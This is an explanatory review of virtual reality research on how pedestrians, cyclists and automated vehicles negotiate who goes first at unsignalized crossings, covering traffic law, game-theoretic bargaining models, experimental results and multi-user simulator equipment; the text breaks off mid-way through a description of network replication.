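# Virtual Reality Studies of How Pedestrians, Cyclists and Automated Vehicles Settle Who Goes First at Crossings Without Traffic Lights

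## What is a right-of-way negotiation, and why stage it in virtual reality?

A right-of-way negotiation is the exchange of movements and signals by which road users settle who goes first where their paths cross and no traffic light sets the order. Traffic researchers call such a place an unsignalized crossing, whether or not it has a zebra marking or signs. Law and custom give some road users priority, called the right-of-way, and people work out the rest by slowing down, edging forward, hanging back and occasionally waving. Researchers reproduce these encounters in virtual reality, using computer-generated streets that a person can walk, cycle or drive through. Much of that work concerns automated vehicles (AVs), which drive themselves and have no human driver to negotiate with.

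For example, a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb to cross a side street at a corner with no traffic lights. A cyclist on the main road plans to ride straight past the side street. Just ahead of the cyclist, an AV is signalling a turn into the side street, which will take it across the cyclist's path and then the pedestrian's. All three will reach the corner within a few seconds.

### What the rules settle

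Under Britain's official rule book, *The Highway Code*, the AV should go last. Rule H2 advises a driver turning into a road to give way to people crossing it or waiting to cross it, and Rule H3 advises the driver not to cut across a cyclist who is going ahead. Both rules use the word "should", so ignoring them is not in itself an offence, though a court may take the lapse as evidence of liability. Rules that use "MUST" are legal duties, and breaking one is a crime.

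A zebra crossing on the side street would improve the pedestrian's position, but only partly. Drivers are legally required to give way to someone on the zebra, but only advised to give way to someone waiting beside it. The full duty therefore begins once the pedestrian has stepped into the road, when misjudging the vehicle is most dangerous. The pedestrian still has to judge whether the approaching vehicle will give way.

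Vehicles often do not yield to pedestrians, even at marked crossings. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) watched 71 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle at a zebra crossing in Munich. The vehicle slowed for the pedestrian in 73% of them and stopped in 55%. Some of the drivers who did not slow may not have realised that the person meant to cross. Automated vehicles also have to work out whether a pedestrian means to cross. In one week, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen robotaxis that failed to stop at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo, the company that runs them, responded that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

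Germany's road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), also favour cyclists and pedestrians at corners. A turning driver must let through cyclists travelling in the same direction and take particular care around pedestrians, waiting for them if necessary. Between vehicles at a junction without signs or lights, whoever comes from the right goes first. The driver who has to wait must show this in good time by how they drive, above all by keeping to a moderate speed.

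Right-before-left can also fail to produce any order. Suppose three cars reach a crossroads together. Car A comes from the south and is going straight on. Car B comes from the east, on A's right, so A must wait for B. Car C comes from the north, on B's right, so B must wait for C. But C is turning left across A's path and has to let oncoming traffic through, so C must wait for A, and none of the three may go.

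Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, used a scene of this kind in virtual reality, with an AV as the oncoming car. All three cars turn left in their version, which they describe as a deadlock. They seem to have misread the rules. Under the StVO, two oncoming left-turners normally turn in front of each other, so the AV did not have to wait for anyone. The three cars would deadlock only if the car facing the AV were going straight on. Participants may well have experienced a deadlock anyway, since few drivers work through the regulations while waiting at a crossroads.

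A real deadlock ends when somebody gives up their priority. The regulations allow this, but other people may rely on the waiver only once they have reached an understanding with the person waiving. According to the textbook of a German driving school, 123fahrschule (2023), when cars arrive from all four directions, one driver has to forgo priority and give the driver on their left an unmistakable hand signal, a gesture an AV cannot make.

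However, the British guidance in *Zebra and parallel crossings* asks drivers not to wave, flash their lights or use the horn to invite pedestrians across, because another vehicle may be approaching. Any sign on an AV that pedestrians read as an invitation to walk raises the same concern.

### Conflict and interaction

Researchers used to mean quite different things by "conflict" and "interaction", which Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) tried to fix in *Defining interactions*. Road safety research had defined a traffic conflict in 1977 as a situation in which a collision is imminent unless somebody changes their movement. This leaves out most of what happens at a crossing, because a pedestrian who is standing still is not on a collision course, even though everyone present can see that they need to settle who goes first.

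Their replacement is the space-sharing conflict, a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users are heading for the same patch of road at the same time. The corner contains two of these, one between the AV and the cyclist and one between the AV and the pedestrian. The definition deliberately depends on an observer, because each road user acts on what they can see. If the pedestrian is looking at a phone and has not noticed an approaching car, the driver may see an obvious conflict while the pedestrian sees none. For a given observer, the conflict ends when they no longer think the road users are heading for the same spot, perhaps because somebody has braked or the pedestrian turns out to be waiting for a bus.

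An interaction is then a situation in which an observer can interpret the behaviour of at least two road users as influenced by such a conflict. If a pedestrian waits while a car goes by at constant speed, and its driver pays the pedestrian no visible attention, only the pedestrian has adapted, so no interaction took place. Even this case is arguable, since the driver may have seen the pedestrian and deliberately looked away to show that the car would not stop.

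### Movement does most of the work

Markkula and colleagues classify communication in traffic by whether the behaviour also changes what the road user does or perceives. Braking early for a pedestrian is implicit communication, because it slows the car and also shows that the driver means to yield. Horns, headlight flashes and hand waves are explicit communication, because they serve only as messages. The classification doesn't depend on intention, so a pedestrian walking briskly towards the kerb implicitly communicates a plan to cross even if they don't mean to signal it.

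Motion cues are what a road user's speed, braking and position reveal about their intention. An AV can also communicate explicitly through an external signal, or eHMI (external human-machine interface), which is a light, text, sound or projection that shows people outside what the vehicle is doing or will do.

In late 2017, Lee and colleagues had observers at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich, on urban roads with speed limits of around 50 km/h. They recorded 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. No driver honked, two flashed their lights, and about 4% made a hand gesture. About 6% of pedestrians gestured, while 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle. The pattern was much the same in all three cities. When the team interviewed some of the pedestrians afterwards, about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used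 no information from the driver. *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (Dey and Terken, 2017) reports a similar result from video of busy crossings, where explicit communication was rare to non-existent and the motion of the vehicles mattered more.

Lee and colleagues planned to record eye contact but dropped the category after a pilot, because observers standing by the road could not tell with certainty whether two people's eyes had met. In the questionnaire, 27% of pedestrians said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, compared with the 6% who gestured.

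Lee and colleagues expected explicit signals to be more common on slower roads, at close quarters and in deadlocks, but they chose none of their six sites for those conditions. A follow-up in a railway station car park, described in the University of Leeds' *interACT* project summary, found marginally more explicit communication at low speed. So the finding that gestures hardly matter holds for ordinary crossings on urban streets, but it is less safe to apply to the three-car standoff, where the law directs drivers to look for a gesture.

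### When nobody is driving

People in some cities already encounter driverless vehicles in daily traffic. In May 2026, Waymo announced a new purpose-built vehicle for public rides without human supervision in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, Bloomberg reported in *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026).

With an AV, other people lose the cues they would get from a driver's face and hands. Markkula and colleagues add that they also lose a less obvious cue, the direction of the driver's gaze. Human drivers have to turn their head and eyes to see, whereas an AV's sensors generally do not point at what they are perceiving. Unless designers add a signal, the only clue that an AV has noticed a pedestrian is a change in how it moves.

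Markkula and colleagues' review of the early experiments suggested that pedestrians read an AV's intentions in much the same way as those of an ordinary car, so this loss may be small if they rely mainly on movement. But movement can be hard to read. Colley and colleagues argue that slowing down is the most ambiguous thing an AV does, because the same deceleration can mean that it is yielding, approaching cautiously or unsure. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video analysis of how people and robots move around each other in public, notes that one difficulty with self-driving cars is that others cannot tell whether a halted car is yielding to somebody.

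External signals on automated vehicles (AVs) are meant to help settle who goes first. Waymo (2024) described icons, displayed on the dome that houses the car's laser scanner, that show pedestrians the car is yielding to them. Colley and colleagues fitted their virtual AV with a band of light on all four sides that pulses slowly when the car is going to yield.

AVs also change what each side can expect of the other. A human driver will probably stop for someone who steps out, but the pedestrian cannot be sure, and that small doubt keeps people on the kerb. An AV that stops for everyone removes the doubt. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, call the result the "Freezing Robot Problem": pedestrians learn that they can push in front every time, and the vehicle makes little or no progress. Waymo appears to be aware of the problem. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis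 Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, watched a Waymo car creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, and that the company said it aims for assertiveness to be more predictable. Testing such a car on the public is a difficult way to find out how assertive it can safely be.

### Street, test track or virtual street

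The great strength of watching real traffic is that people face real risks, but observers cannot control the encounters. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Who goes first?* why this makes cause and effect hard to separate. Suppose the records show that pedestrians often step out when the time gap, the seconds an approaching vehicle needs to reach the crossing at its present speed, is only three or four seconds. Most people may find such a gap acceptable. Or people in a hurry may both arrive at the kerb when gaps are short and take more risks, in which case the gap affects their decision less than it seems to. Filtering the data cannot rule this out, because hurry is not recorded.

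*Quo-Vadis Multi-Agent Automotive Research?* (Bazilinskyy, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports on a fifteen-person workshop at a 2024 conference on automotive interfaces. The group that discussed real-world studies with several road users agreed that they are expensive, slow, hard to set up and risky, and that traffic law and custom differ from country to country. Studies of more than one person at a time are uncommon by any method. Nearly half of the nineteen researchers who filled in an accompanying questionnaire had never done one.

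A test track gives the experimenter a real vehicle and control over the encounter, but it cannot expose pedestrians to real danger. Kalantari and colleagues wrote in 2023 that for ethical reasons pedestrians cannot cross in front of AVs there. Soni and Fox have since had people do so, with precautions. Their vehicle, a small one-seater, could go no faster than 0.2 m/s, and a safety passenger held down a switch that cut the motors when released. To match the car's speed, the 27 pedestrians had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to about a quarter of their normal pace. Each made 20 crossings. Although the experimenter kept adjusting the car's starting point to make the two meet, only 572 of 5,773 recorded data points fell within a conflict.

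The passenger had to stop the car three times. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. The safeguard therefore changed the behaviour being measured, and it may have affected the main result too. Soni and Fox fitted a game-theoretic model in which each side repeatedly chooses to go slow or fast, and in which the penalty for a crash is the amount of time a person would give up to avoid it. The best fit was three seconds, whereas one would expect something like millions for a real collision. Soni and Fox suspect that people were partly avoiding the discomfort of coming too close. That is plausible, but at these speeds the data cannot separate that discomfort from the effect of knowing that nobody would get hurt.

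Virtual reality removes the physical danger while keeping traffic at realistic speeds. An experimenter can send a car towards the crossing at normal speed, give it a time gap of three seconds in one trial and seven in the next, add or remove a zebra, and repeat the whole set with the next participant. The computer logs every position. However, participants have less fear of being hit, and researchers have to test how closely their behaviour matches what they would do in a real street. Controlling the experiment also makes it harder to keep the scenes natural. The workshop participants wanted what they called "pseudo-naturalistic interaction", scenes that feel authentic and remain measurable. They found this especially hard to achieve with several people present, because each person's behaviour changes the situation for the others.

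Most studies use one of two displays. The more common is the headset, which covers the eyes and shows a scene that shifts as the head moves. It is comparatively cheap and adaptable. Colley and colleagues used the same headset model for all three roles in their study. Pedestrians walked in a space of about 7 by 2 metres, drivers sat at a gaming steering wheel with pedals, and cyclists rode a stationary bicycle while a machine blew wind at them.

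The alternative to a headset is the CAVE, a room with the scene projected on its walls and floor. The one at the University of Leeds that Kalantari and colleagues used has eight projectors and measures 9 by 4 metres, enough to walk across a full traffic lane. Pedestrians wear lightweight tracking glasses so that the projected street keeps the right perspective as they move their heads, and they can still see their own bodies. Such rooms are expensive to build and run, so few institutions have one. Some researchers use an ordinary monitor instead, which is far less immersive but lets them reach far more participants.

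The choice of display does not determine what kind of road user the participant faces. Kalantari and colleagues point out that most earlier virtual reality studies put one person opposite a pre-programmed road user. If a car follows its programme whatever the pedestrian does, only the pedestrian adapts, so the encounter is not an interaction as Markkula and colleagues define it. It is also unclear whether the pedestrian would have made the same decision when facing another person.

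## Who or what controls each road user in the scene?

If a researcher rebuilds the side-street corner in virtual reality and recruits one person to play the pedestrian, the turning AV and the cyclist still need to be controlled. They can follow a fixed script, a rule for reacting to the pedestrian, or a decision model based on a prediction of what the pedestrian will probably do, or other people can control them live. Each choice limits what the researcher can learn from the experiment.

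### Fixed scripts

A scripted road user follows a path and speeds that the researcher chose beforehand. In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024), an AV drove towards a crosswalk where virtual pedestrians were waiting alongside the participant. The AV braked moderately, braked as if in an emergency, or did not yield. The virtual pedestrians' behaviour also varied to give the participant different social cues. Each participant experienced seven combinations of AV and pedestrian behaviour in random order.

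A scripted car does the same thing for every participant, so the researcher can attribute a difference in crossing to the braking or to the other pedestrians. A script is enough for a question such as how short a time gap people will accept.

A pedestrian cannot negotiate with a scripted car, because only the pedestrian can adapt. Some studies instead show participants pre-recorded 360-degree video. It looks more real than computer graphics, but Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2022) point out in *Insertion of real agents behaviors in CARLA autonomous driving simulator* that it makes any interaction impossible.

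### Reactive rules

A reactive rule ties the car's movement to something the participant does. In *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020), the approaching vehicle could slow down or stop depending on where the participant was on the road. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019), one car braked gently, at 1.3 m/s², when the pedestrian entered its lane. Another crept along and then accelerated to 8 km/h if the pedestrian was in the lane but looking elsewhere. A third mirrored the pedestrian's movements after a slight delay.

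Rules like these show how people treat a car with a known policy, including whether they discover and exploit that policy. But the experimenter picks the trigger, which largely determines the outcome. If the car brakes for anyone in its lane, anyone who steps out early enough goes first, and the share of pedestrians who go first only measures how many were bold enough to do so. The car has nothing to gain or lose, and the experiment never tests whether the pedestrian would back down.

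Rules also fill the rest of the street. Farooq, Cherchi and Sobhani (2018), in *Virtual Immersive Reality for Stated Preference Travel Behaviour Experiments*, built a system that can run more than 10,000 simulated road users while refreshing the headset 90 times a second. Their cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how a driver follows the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

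In this equation, v is the car's speed, v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, s is the distance to whatever is in front, and a is the car's maximum acceleration. The desired distance, s\*, is a minimum spacing plus a safe following time multiplied by v, plus a term that grows when the car is approaching whatever is in front. On an empty road, the car speeds up to v₀ and stays there. When s falls below s\*, it brakes.

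With typical settings, the formula makes a car travelling at 50 km/h brake at just under 3 m/s² when a person is standing in the road 60 metres ahead, which is firm but ordinary braking. At 30 metres it gives more than 11 m/s², which is more than tyres can deliver, so a simulation has to cap it. The formula has no term for pedestrians, so somebody waiting at the kerb has no effect on the car unless a programmer decides to count them as an obstacle. That decision determines who has priority.

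For walkers, Farooq and colleagues used the social force model, which applies Newton's second law to people. One force pulls the walker towards a destination at a preferred speed. Other forces push the walker away from people, obstacles and vehicles, more strongly the closer they are. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists uses of the model ranging from single encounters with vehicles to large pedestrian flows. Farooq and colleagues also adapted the model for their cyclists, because they knew of no dedicated cycling model.

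Models of this kind produce convincing background traffic but are poor at negotiating who goes first. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* that road users in these models behave mostly like moving objects and don't consider each other's intentions before each decision. Some researchers therefore add a decision-making layer. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a survey, describes a model by Johora and Müller in which a route planner and social forces handle ordinary movement and a small game handles conflicts with a car. In this game, the pedestrian can continue, slow down or change course, and the car can continue or slow down.

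### The game of chicken

Most bargaining models start from the game of chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers drive straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. For example, a pedestrian and an AV reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, and each must choose to go or wait without seeing the other's choice. The penalty for each outcome is measured in seconds, meaning the time a person would give up to avoid it.

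| | AV goes | AV waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | both lose C (a crash) | pedestrian loses 0, AV loses d |
| **Pedestrian waits** | pedestrian loses d, AV loses 0 | both lose e |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. In the two obvious ones here, either the pedestrian goes and the AV waits, or the reverse. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with odds that make going and waiting equally good for the other side.

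Let p be the probability that the AV goes. If the pedestrian goes, the average cost is pC. If the pedestrian waits, it is pd + (1 − p)e. The two are equal when

p = e / (C − d + e)

Both sides face the same losses, so the pedestrian goes with the same probability, p, as the other road user. Suppose each loses the equivalent of C = 1,000 seconds in a crash, d = 3 seconds by yielding while the other goes, and e = 5 seconds if both wait. Then p is 5/1,002, or about 0.5%. Both wait in 99% of encounters, exactly one goes in about 1%, and both go in about one in 40,000.

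Mutual hesitation can therefore arise without confusion or excess politeness, because waiting is a much smaller loss than crashing. Each side loses about 5 seconds on average, compared with 3 for giving way to someone who then goes, so even the one who gives way would be better off if the order were clear. A zebra crossing or a visibly braking car can do this by steering both sides towards one of the two orderly equilibria.

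Impatience also shortens the standoff, but it raises the chance that both sides go at the same time. If a queue builds up and each side loses 60 seconds instead of 5 by standing still, each side's probability of going rises to nearly 6%, and both go in roughly one encounter in 300.

Real encounters rarely match these assumptions. One road user usually arrives a little earlier, the law often favours one of them, and both can watch what the other is doing. So the 99% figure does not predict what happens on a real street, but it suggests why a perfectly balanced encounter is so awkward.

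The same table explains the Freezing Robot Problem, in which pedestrians push in front of an AV that always yields. Here p is zero, so a pedestrian loses nothing by going and 5 seconds by waiting. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, report that automated minibuses in trials in European cities stopped for anyone who stepped in front of them. After a few days, some pedestrians appeared to have learned this, and somebody stepped out on purpose about once every three hours.

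A little doubt about whether the AV will yield would change the calculation. With the values above, the pedestrian should wait if the chance of the AV going exceeds 0.5%. If people value avoiding a crash at a million seconds, the threshold drops to about one in 200,000.

### Playing it turn by turn

Road users approach each other over several seconds and adjust as they go, rather than making one blind choice. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) therefore turned the game into a sequence of choices, which they call Sequential Chicken. Soni and Fox later ran this model on their slow one-seater.

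The model divides each path into squares and time into turns. On every turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). If both end up at or next to the point where their paths cross, both receive the crash penalty. Otherwise each receives a penalty only for the time it took to get through. The program works backwards from the crossing, treating each position as a single round of chicken whose payoffs are the values already computed for the positions that follow.

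Each player becomes more likely to yield as the two get closer, but the probability per turn levels off at about one half. If both players are three squares from the crossing point and both go fast, they collide. If both go slow, they land two squares away, and every possible move from there brings them into the collision zone together. They miss each other only if one goes fast and the other slow, so each might as well choose either speed with equal probability. The model doesn't let players stop, because both might then wait forever and the calculation would never finish.

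Soni and Fox found that their model fitted pedestrians well between about four metres and one metre from the collision point. Closer than that, it predicted that pedestrians would yield about half the time, but they almost always did. This discrepancy matters little for the outcome because most people had yielded long before. Of the moments of conflict, the pedestrian eventually won 57% and the car 43%.

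Camara and Fox (2020) conclude from the model that whoever yields first is more likely to lose, and that if an AV signals its intentions only through its position, there must be some small probability of a collision. They regard that probability as the threat that stops people from stepping out deliberately.

An AV that follows the theory to the letter must occasionally keep going towards somebody who is also keeping going. Regulators seem very unlikely to approve that, however small the probability. Soni and Fox suggest that the car could instead come uncomfortably close to people more often and never need to hit anyone. Their data cannot show whether this would work on a street, for the reasons given earlier, but it seems much more promising than a credible threat of collision.

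### Meeting a bargaining car in virtual reality

Before the one-seater, Camara, Fox and their colleagues had people play Sequential Chicken first as a board game, then by stepping between squares on a floor, then by walking freely towards each other. In these laboratory games, participants cared more about saving time than about avoiding a "collision", apparently because they wanted to win. Virtual reality was meant to make them want to avoid the collision.

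In a first trial, *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Camara, Dickinson and Merat, 2019) found that people valued avoiding a collision about eight times as much as saving 0.02 seconds. Taken literally, this ratio means they would have accepted being hit to save about 0.16 seconds.

The 2021 paper reports three further experiments. In the first, 11 people wearing headsets started about 4 metres from the crossing point while a car approached from 40 metres away at 30 km/h. At that speed the car would arrive in just under 5 seconds, close to when the pedestrian would. It could slow to 15 km/h, and it updated its choice every 0.02 seconds based on the pedestrian's position. Nobody told the participants that the car was automated or that it was playing a game.

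In the first experiment, pedestrians crossed first in only 6 of 55 encounters. Most slowed down very soon after seeing the car, which then went through. In the second experiment, the nine participants crossed first in 12 of 130 encounters. The third experiment had six participants and used a narrow park path instead of a road and, instead of a car, a small pod that could slow to 4 km/h. Pedestrians went first in 30 of 88 encounters (34%) in this setting.

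Camara and colleagues attribute the jump to the lower speed, and argue that people respond to how a vehicle behaves, not how it looks. That fits what is known about motion cues. But the vehicle, the path and the minimum speed all changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the jump. It also matters that the car never stops, because a cautious person who waits for it to halt will always let it go first.

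The fitted values are somewhat suspect. In all three experiments the best fit gave a crash cost of 330 and a value of time of zero. Camara and colleagues describe this as valuing the avoidance of a crash 330 times as much as saving 0.02 seconds, but the ratio of 330 to 0 is not 330. The fit implies that saving time played no measurable part in people's decisions. The values were also identical for the park path and the road, although people crossed nearly four times as often on the path. To produce these values, the model had to treat 32% of actions in the second experiment and 21% in the third as random. The move to virtual reality clearly made people more careful than they had been in the laboratory games. I would not use these values in a real car, although the experiments were meant to make that possible.

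### Live participants

The remaining option is to let another person control the car. Both sides can then adapt to each other and settle together who goes first. No two encounters unfold alike, so researchers cannot repeat one exactly, and they have to analyse pairs of people instead of individuals. Because a person drives the car, the results also show how people negotiate with each other rather than with an AV.

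A live person can also interact with an AV's software. Martín Serrano and colleagues put a pedestrian wearing motion sensors into CARLA, an open-source simulator for testing automated driving, so that the car's simulated cameras and laser scanner could detect the person's body and posture. Only six people tried this early version, and some said they felt no real threat.

The word "multi-agent" does not distinguish live road users from simulated ones. Programmers call anything that moves under its own control an agent, so a street with one participant and thousands of simulated walkers has thousands of agents. Azimi and Tavakoli (2025), in *Simulation for All*, count only real people, so they call a simulator multi-agent only if it has two or more live participants. Most of the multi-agent platforms in their review had just two.

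### Do people play the equilibrium?

Researchers can test the bargaining models against encounters between live people. Kalantari, Markkula and Uzondu (2022), in *Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions at Uncontrolled Locations*, made an early attempt at this by linking a desktop driving simulator to the Leeds CAVE. Their game-theoretic model captured pedestrians' choices well overall. Pedestrians were less likely to cross in front of an AV than in front of a human-driven car, seemingly because the two vehicles moved differently.

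In the fuller test, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues compared five models using 1,280 encounters between 32 pairs of drivers and pedestrians in linked simulators. Half the encounters were at a zebra crossing. The simplest model, a logit model, uses the time gap, the pedestrian's waiting time and the type of crossing to estimate the probability that the pedestrian goes first. The other four are game-theory models, each combining one of two payoff tables with one of two ways of solving the game. One table came from earlier work, and the other is a revision that makes claiming priority riskier for whoever lacks the right-of-way.

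The two ways of solving the game were the mixed equilibrium and a dual accumulator borrowed from psychology. In the accumulator, each side starts with no preference. It estimates how likely the other is to go, uses that estimate to work out the value of going and of waiting, and shifts its preference a little. Both sides repeat this until the probabilities stop changing.

*Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models* (Kalantari, 2023) gives the detailed scores. The error is the typical difference between the predicted and observed probability that the pedestrian went first. BIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better.

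| Model | Parameters | Error, zebra | Error, no zebra | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 128 | 0.150 | 0.195 | 1,544 |
| Original payoffs, mixed equilibrium | 96 | 0.262 | 0.339 | 1,778 |
| Original payoffs, dual accumulator | 99 | 0.209 | 0.290 | 1,667 |
| Revised payoffs, mixed equilibrium | 160 | 0.237 | 0.568 | 2,810 |
| Revised payoffs, dual accumulator | 162 | 0.088 | 0.139 | 1,541 |

The revised payoffs produced both the best model and the worst, depending on how the players solved the game. Without a zebra crossing, the mixed equilibrium did worse than a model that always predicted 50%, whose error could not exceed 0.5. Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to the fact that, in a mixed equilibrium, each side's chance of going depends only on the other side's payoffs. In the worked example, making a crash ten times worse for the pedestrian alone would leave the pedestrian's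 chance of going at 0.5% and cut the AV's to 0.05%. Real pedestrians who feared a crash more would surely go less often.

They tested only the mixed Nash equilibrium, so their conclusion that road users do not behave in line with the Nash equilibrium goes a little too far. The pedestrian going while the driver waits is also an equilibrium, and it describes what happened at the zebra crossing at all but the shortest time gaps.

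The best model's lead also calls for caution. Two of its 162 parameters are common to everyone and the other 160 describe individual pairs, so there are about eight encounters per parameter. It barely beats the logit model on BIC, but clearly beats it on AIC, a similar measure that penalises extra parameters less (706 against 885). Kalantari later tried the models on sensor recordings of real crossings in Leeds and got similar results, though the models differed less.

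Unlike a logit model, the accumulator also predicts decision times. These correlated only weakly (0.21) with how long pedestrians took to start crossing. One likely reason is that the model uses only the situation at the start and doesn't account for the car getting closer.

Evidence-accumulation models deal with timing more directly. They assume that a person gathers noisy evidence that it is safe to go and acts when the total reaches a threshold. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews 28 publications that apply these models to traffic, some to single decisions and others to continuous control of movement. On its own, such a model usually describes one person deciding about a car and leaves out how the driver interprets the pedestrian.

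*Explaining human interactions on the road* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combines evidence accumulation with game theory. Its simulated driver and pedestrian each perceive the other imperfectly, estimate how the other will respond to their actions, and value the whole future of the encounter, giving later outcomes less weight. The team started from five behaviours seen in real traffic and added assumptions until the model reproduced them.

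One of these habits is stopping short, when a driver brakes harder than necessary, to encourage a pedestrian to cross. In the simulations, a driver who looked only half a second ahead never did this, but one who looked further ahead did, because braking harder now makes the pedestrian more likely to set off, which saves the driver time later. Another habit is that pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding. The simulated pedestrian did this because it was uncertain when the car would arrive. The car was as likely to arrive earlier than expected as later, but arriving earlier would be much worse.

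The finished model then predicted how the outcomes of the same 1,280 encounters would vary with time gap and priority, without being fitted to those data. This is stronger evidence than a close fit, particularly one with 162 parameters. But some versions of the model tended to "get stuck", leaving a road user standing still indefinitely, and Markkula and colleagues excluded those versions before making the predictions. They attribute much of the problem to their accumulation formula and suggest more general ones.

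A simulated pedestrian must do more than reproduce the average outcome if it is to replace a live one. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares existing models on ten crossing behaviours, including the decision to step out, reactions to danger in mid-crossing, and whether people cross a multi-lane road in one go or lane by lane. The Leeds data mainly cover the decision to step out, since each encounter began with the pedestrian stepping up to the kerb.

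## How are several people linked in one virtual street?

To put live people in the human roles at the side-street corner, a laboratory needs equipment that lets each of them walk, cycle or drive indoors, and a network that keeps everyone's position consistent across several computers. Both the equipment and the network change the encounter, and some of the changes make it easier for one road user to go first.

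### Walking

The most direct method is to have the pedestrian wear a headset and walk in a large empty room, where each metre of floor matches a metre of virtual street. Xu (2025), in *Studying the Interaction between Vulnerable Road Users and Automated Vehicle*, used this method at Delft University of Technology in a simulator for pedestrians and cyclists. Six base stations around the room tracked the participants, and the headsets were wireless, so participants had no cables to trip over.

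The size of the room limits what can happen in the virtual street. The Delft laboratory measured about 11 by 5 metres. Xu planned to start two participants 4 metres apart, far enough that they would not automatically behave as a group but close enough that a signal on the automated vehicle would concern them both. Because the base stations stood on tripods along the sides, Xu cut the distance to 3 metres so that people could walk safely. The experiment was partly about how another person's presence affects crossing, so the shape of the room may have influenced the result.

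A headset also narrows the view. The Delft model showed about 110 degrees, whereas people normally see close to 200, so a pedestrian looking straight ahead could miss a car approaching from the side until they turned their head.

A CAVE doesn't restrict the view in this way, but it draws the street from only one person's viewpoint. A second person in the same room would see the wrong perspective, and a car heading towards one of them might seem to the other to be heading somewhere else. Adding a second pedestrian normally requires a second CAVE or a headset.

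At Villanova University, Azimi and Tavakoli saved space with an omnidirectional treadmill, which lets a person walk in any direction while staying in place. The pedestrian wears special shoes and a back support that also tracks which way the body faces. The system records walking speed, step length and turns.

The drawback of the treadmill is that the walker never moves forward, so the inner ear doesn't sense starting or stopping. Sliding a foot over a surface also differs from stepping off a kerb. If someone shifts their weight, takes half a step and then changes their mind, the treadmill may register the movement late or not at all. This could matter a great deal, because researchers often time a pedestrian's first step. Xu cites earlier research in which real walking produced more natural movement and a stronger feeling of being in the scene than other ways of moving through virtual reality.

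### Cycling and driving

Cyclists usually ride a real bicycle on a trainer, a stand that holds the bike in place and resists the rear wheel. Xu's bicycle had a small computer that measured wheel speed and braking, but it had no working steering. Cyclists in the Delft study could therefore only ride straight ahead and negotiate by changing speed, whereas at the real corner they could also swerve around the turning AV.

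The missing steering also made some participants feel sick on the bicycle, where their eyes saw movement that their inner ear could not feel. Pedestrians reported very little motion sickness. Of the twelve people who left usable suggestions, three asked for steering. Participants filled in the sickness questionnaire only once, after both walking and cycling, so the scores combine the effects of both.

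The Villanova bicycle does have steering, which the software works out from the position of hand-held controllers. A device raises and lowers the front of the bike on hills, a fan blows harder as the rider speeds up, and the software can imitate an electric bicycle. The fan is partly meant to reduce sickness by letting riders feel wind that matches the motion they see. Colley and colleagues report that wind reduced sickness in their internal tests, but these were informal and so are weak evidence.

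Drivers use a seat with a steering wheel and pedals. The Villanova cockpit stands on a platform that moves with the virtual car. Such a platform can tilt the driver to imitate braking, but it cannot reproduce the full force of an emergency stop. Without that force, drivers find it harder to judge how sharply they are slowing down, so a pedestrian watching the car may see rougher braking than on a real road.

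The steering wheel also has to push back against the driver's hands. In *CARLAverse*, Rebling, Nenninger and Kriesten (2026) describe an open platform built on the CARLA simulator that joins drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. They say the forces on a wheel often need to update several hundred times a second to feel realistic. Their software cuts all force if the connection drops, because a powerful motor could otherwise lock the wheel or spin it uncontrollably.

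Sound matters to all three roles, since people on a real street often hear a car before they see it. Four of the twelve people who made suggestions at Delft wanted more vehicle noise. Rebling and colleagues' platform places each tyre and siren sound at a point in the virtual street, and each participant's computer mixes the sounds for that person's position.

### From one computer to the next

Each participant normally has their own computer, because a headset needs a fresh image for each eye about 90 times a second. Suppose that a pedestrian uses computer A and a cyclist uses computer B, and that both are connected to a server, the machine that keeps the master copy of the scene. When the pedestrian takes a step, the following happens:

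1. Sensors report the movement to computer A, which redraws the pedestrian's own view at once.
2. Computer A sends the pedestrian's new position and body pose to the server.
3. The server updates the master copy, which also includes the AV.
4. The server sends the change to computer B. Game developers call this copying of the scene to other machines replication.
5. Computer B moves the pedestrian's figure the next time it draws an image, up to 11 milliseconds later.

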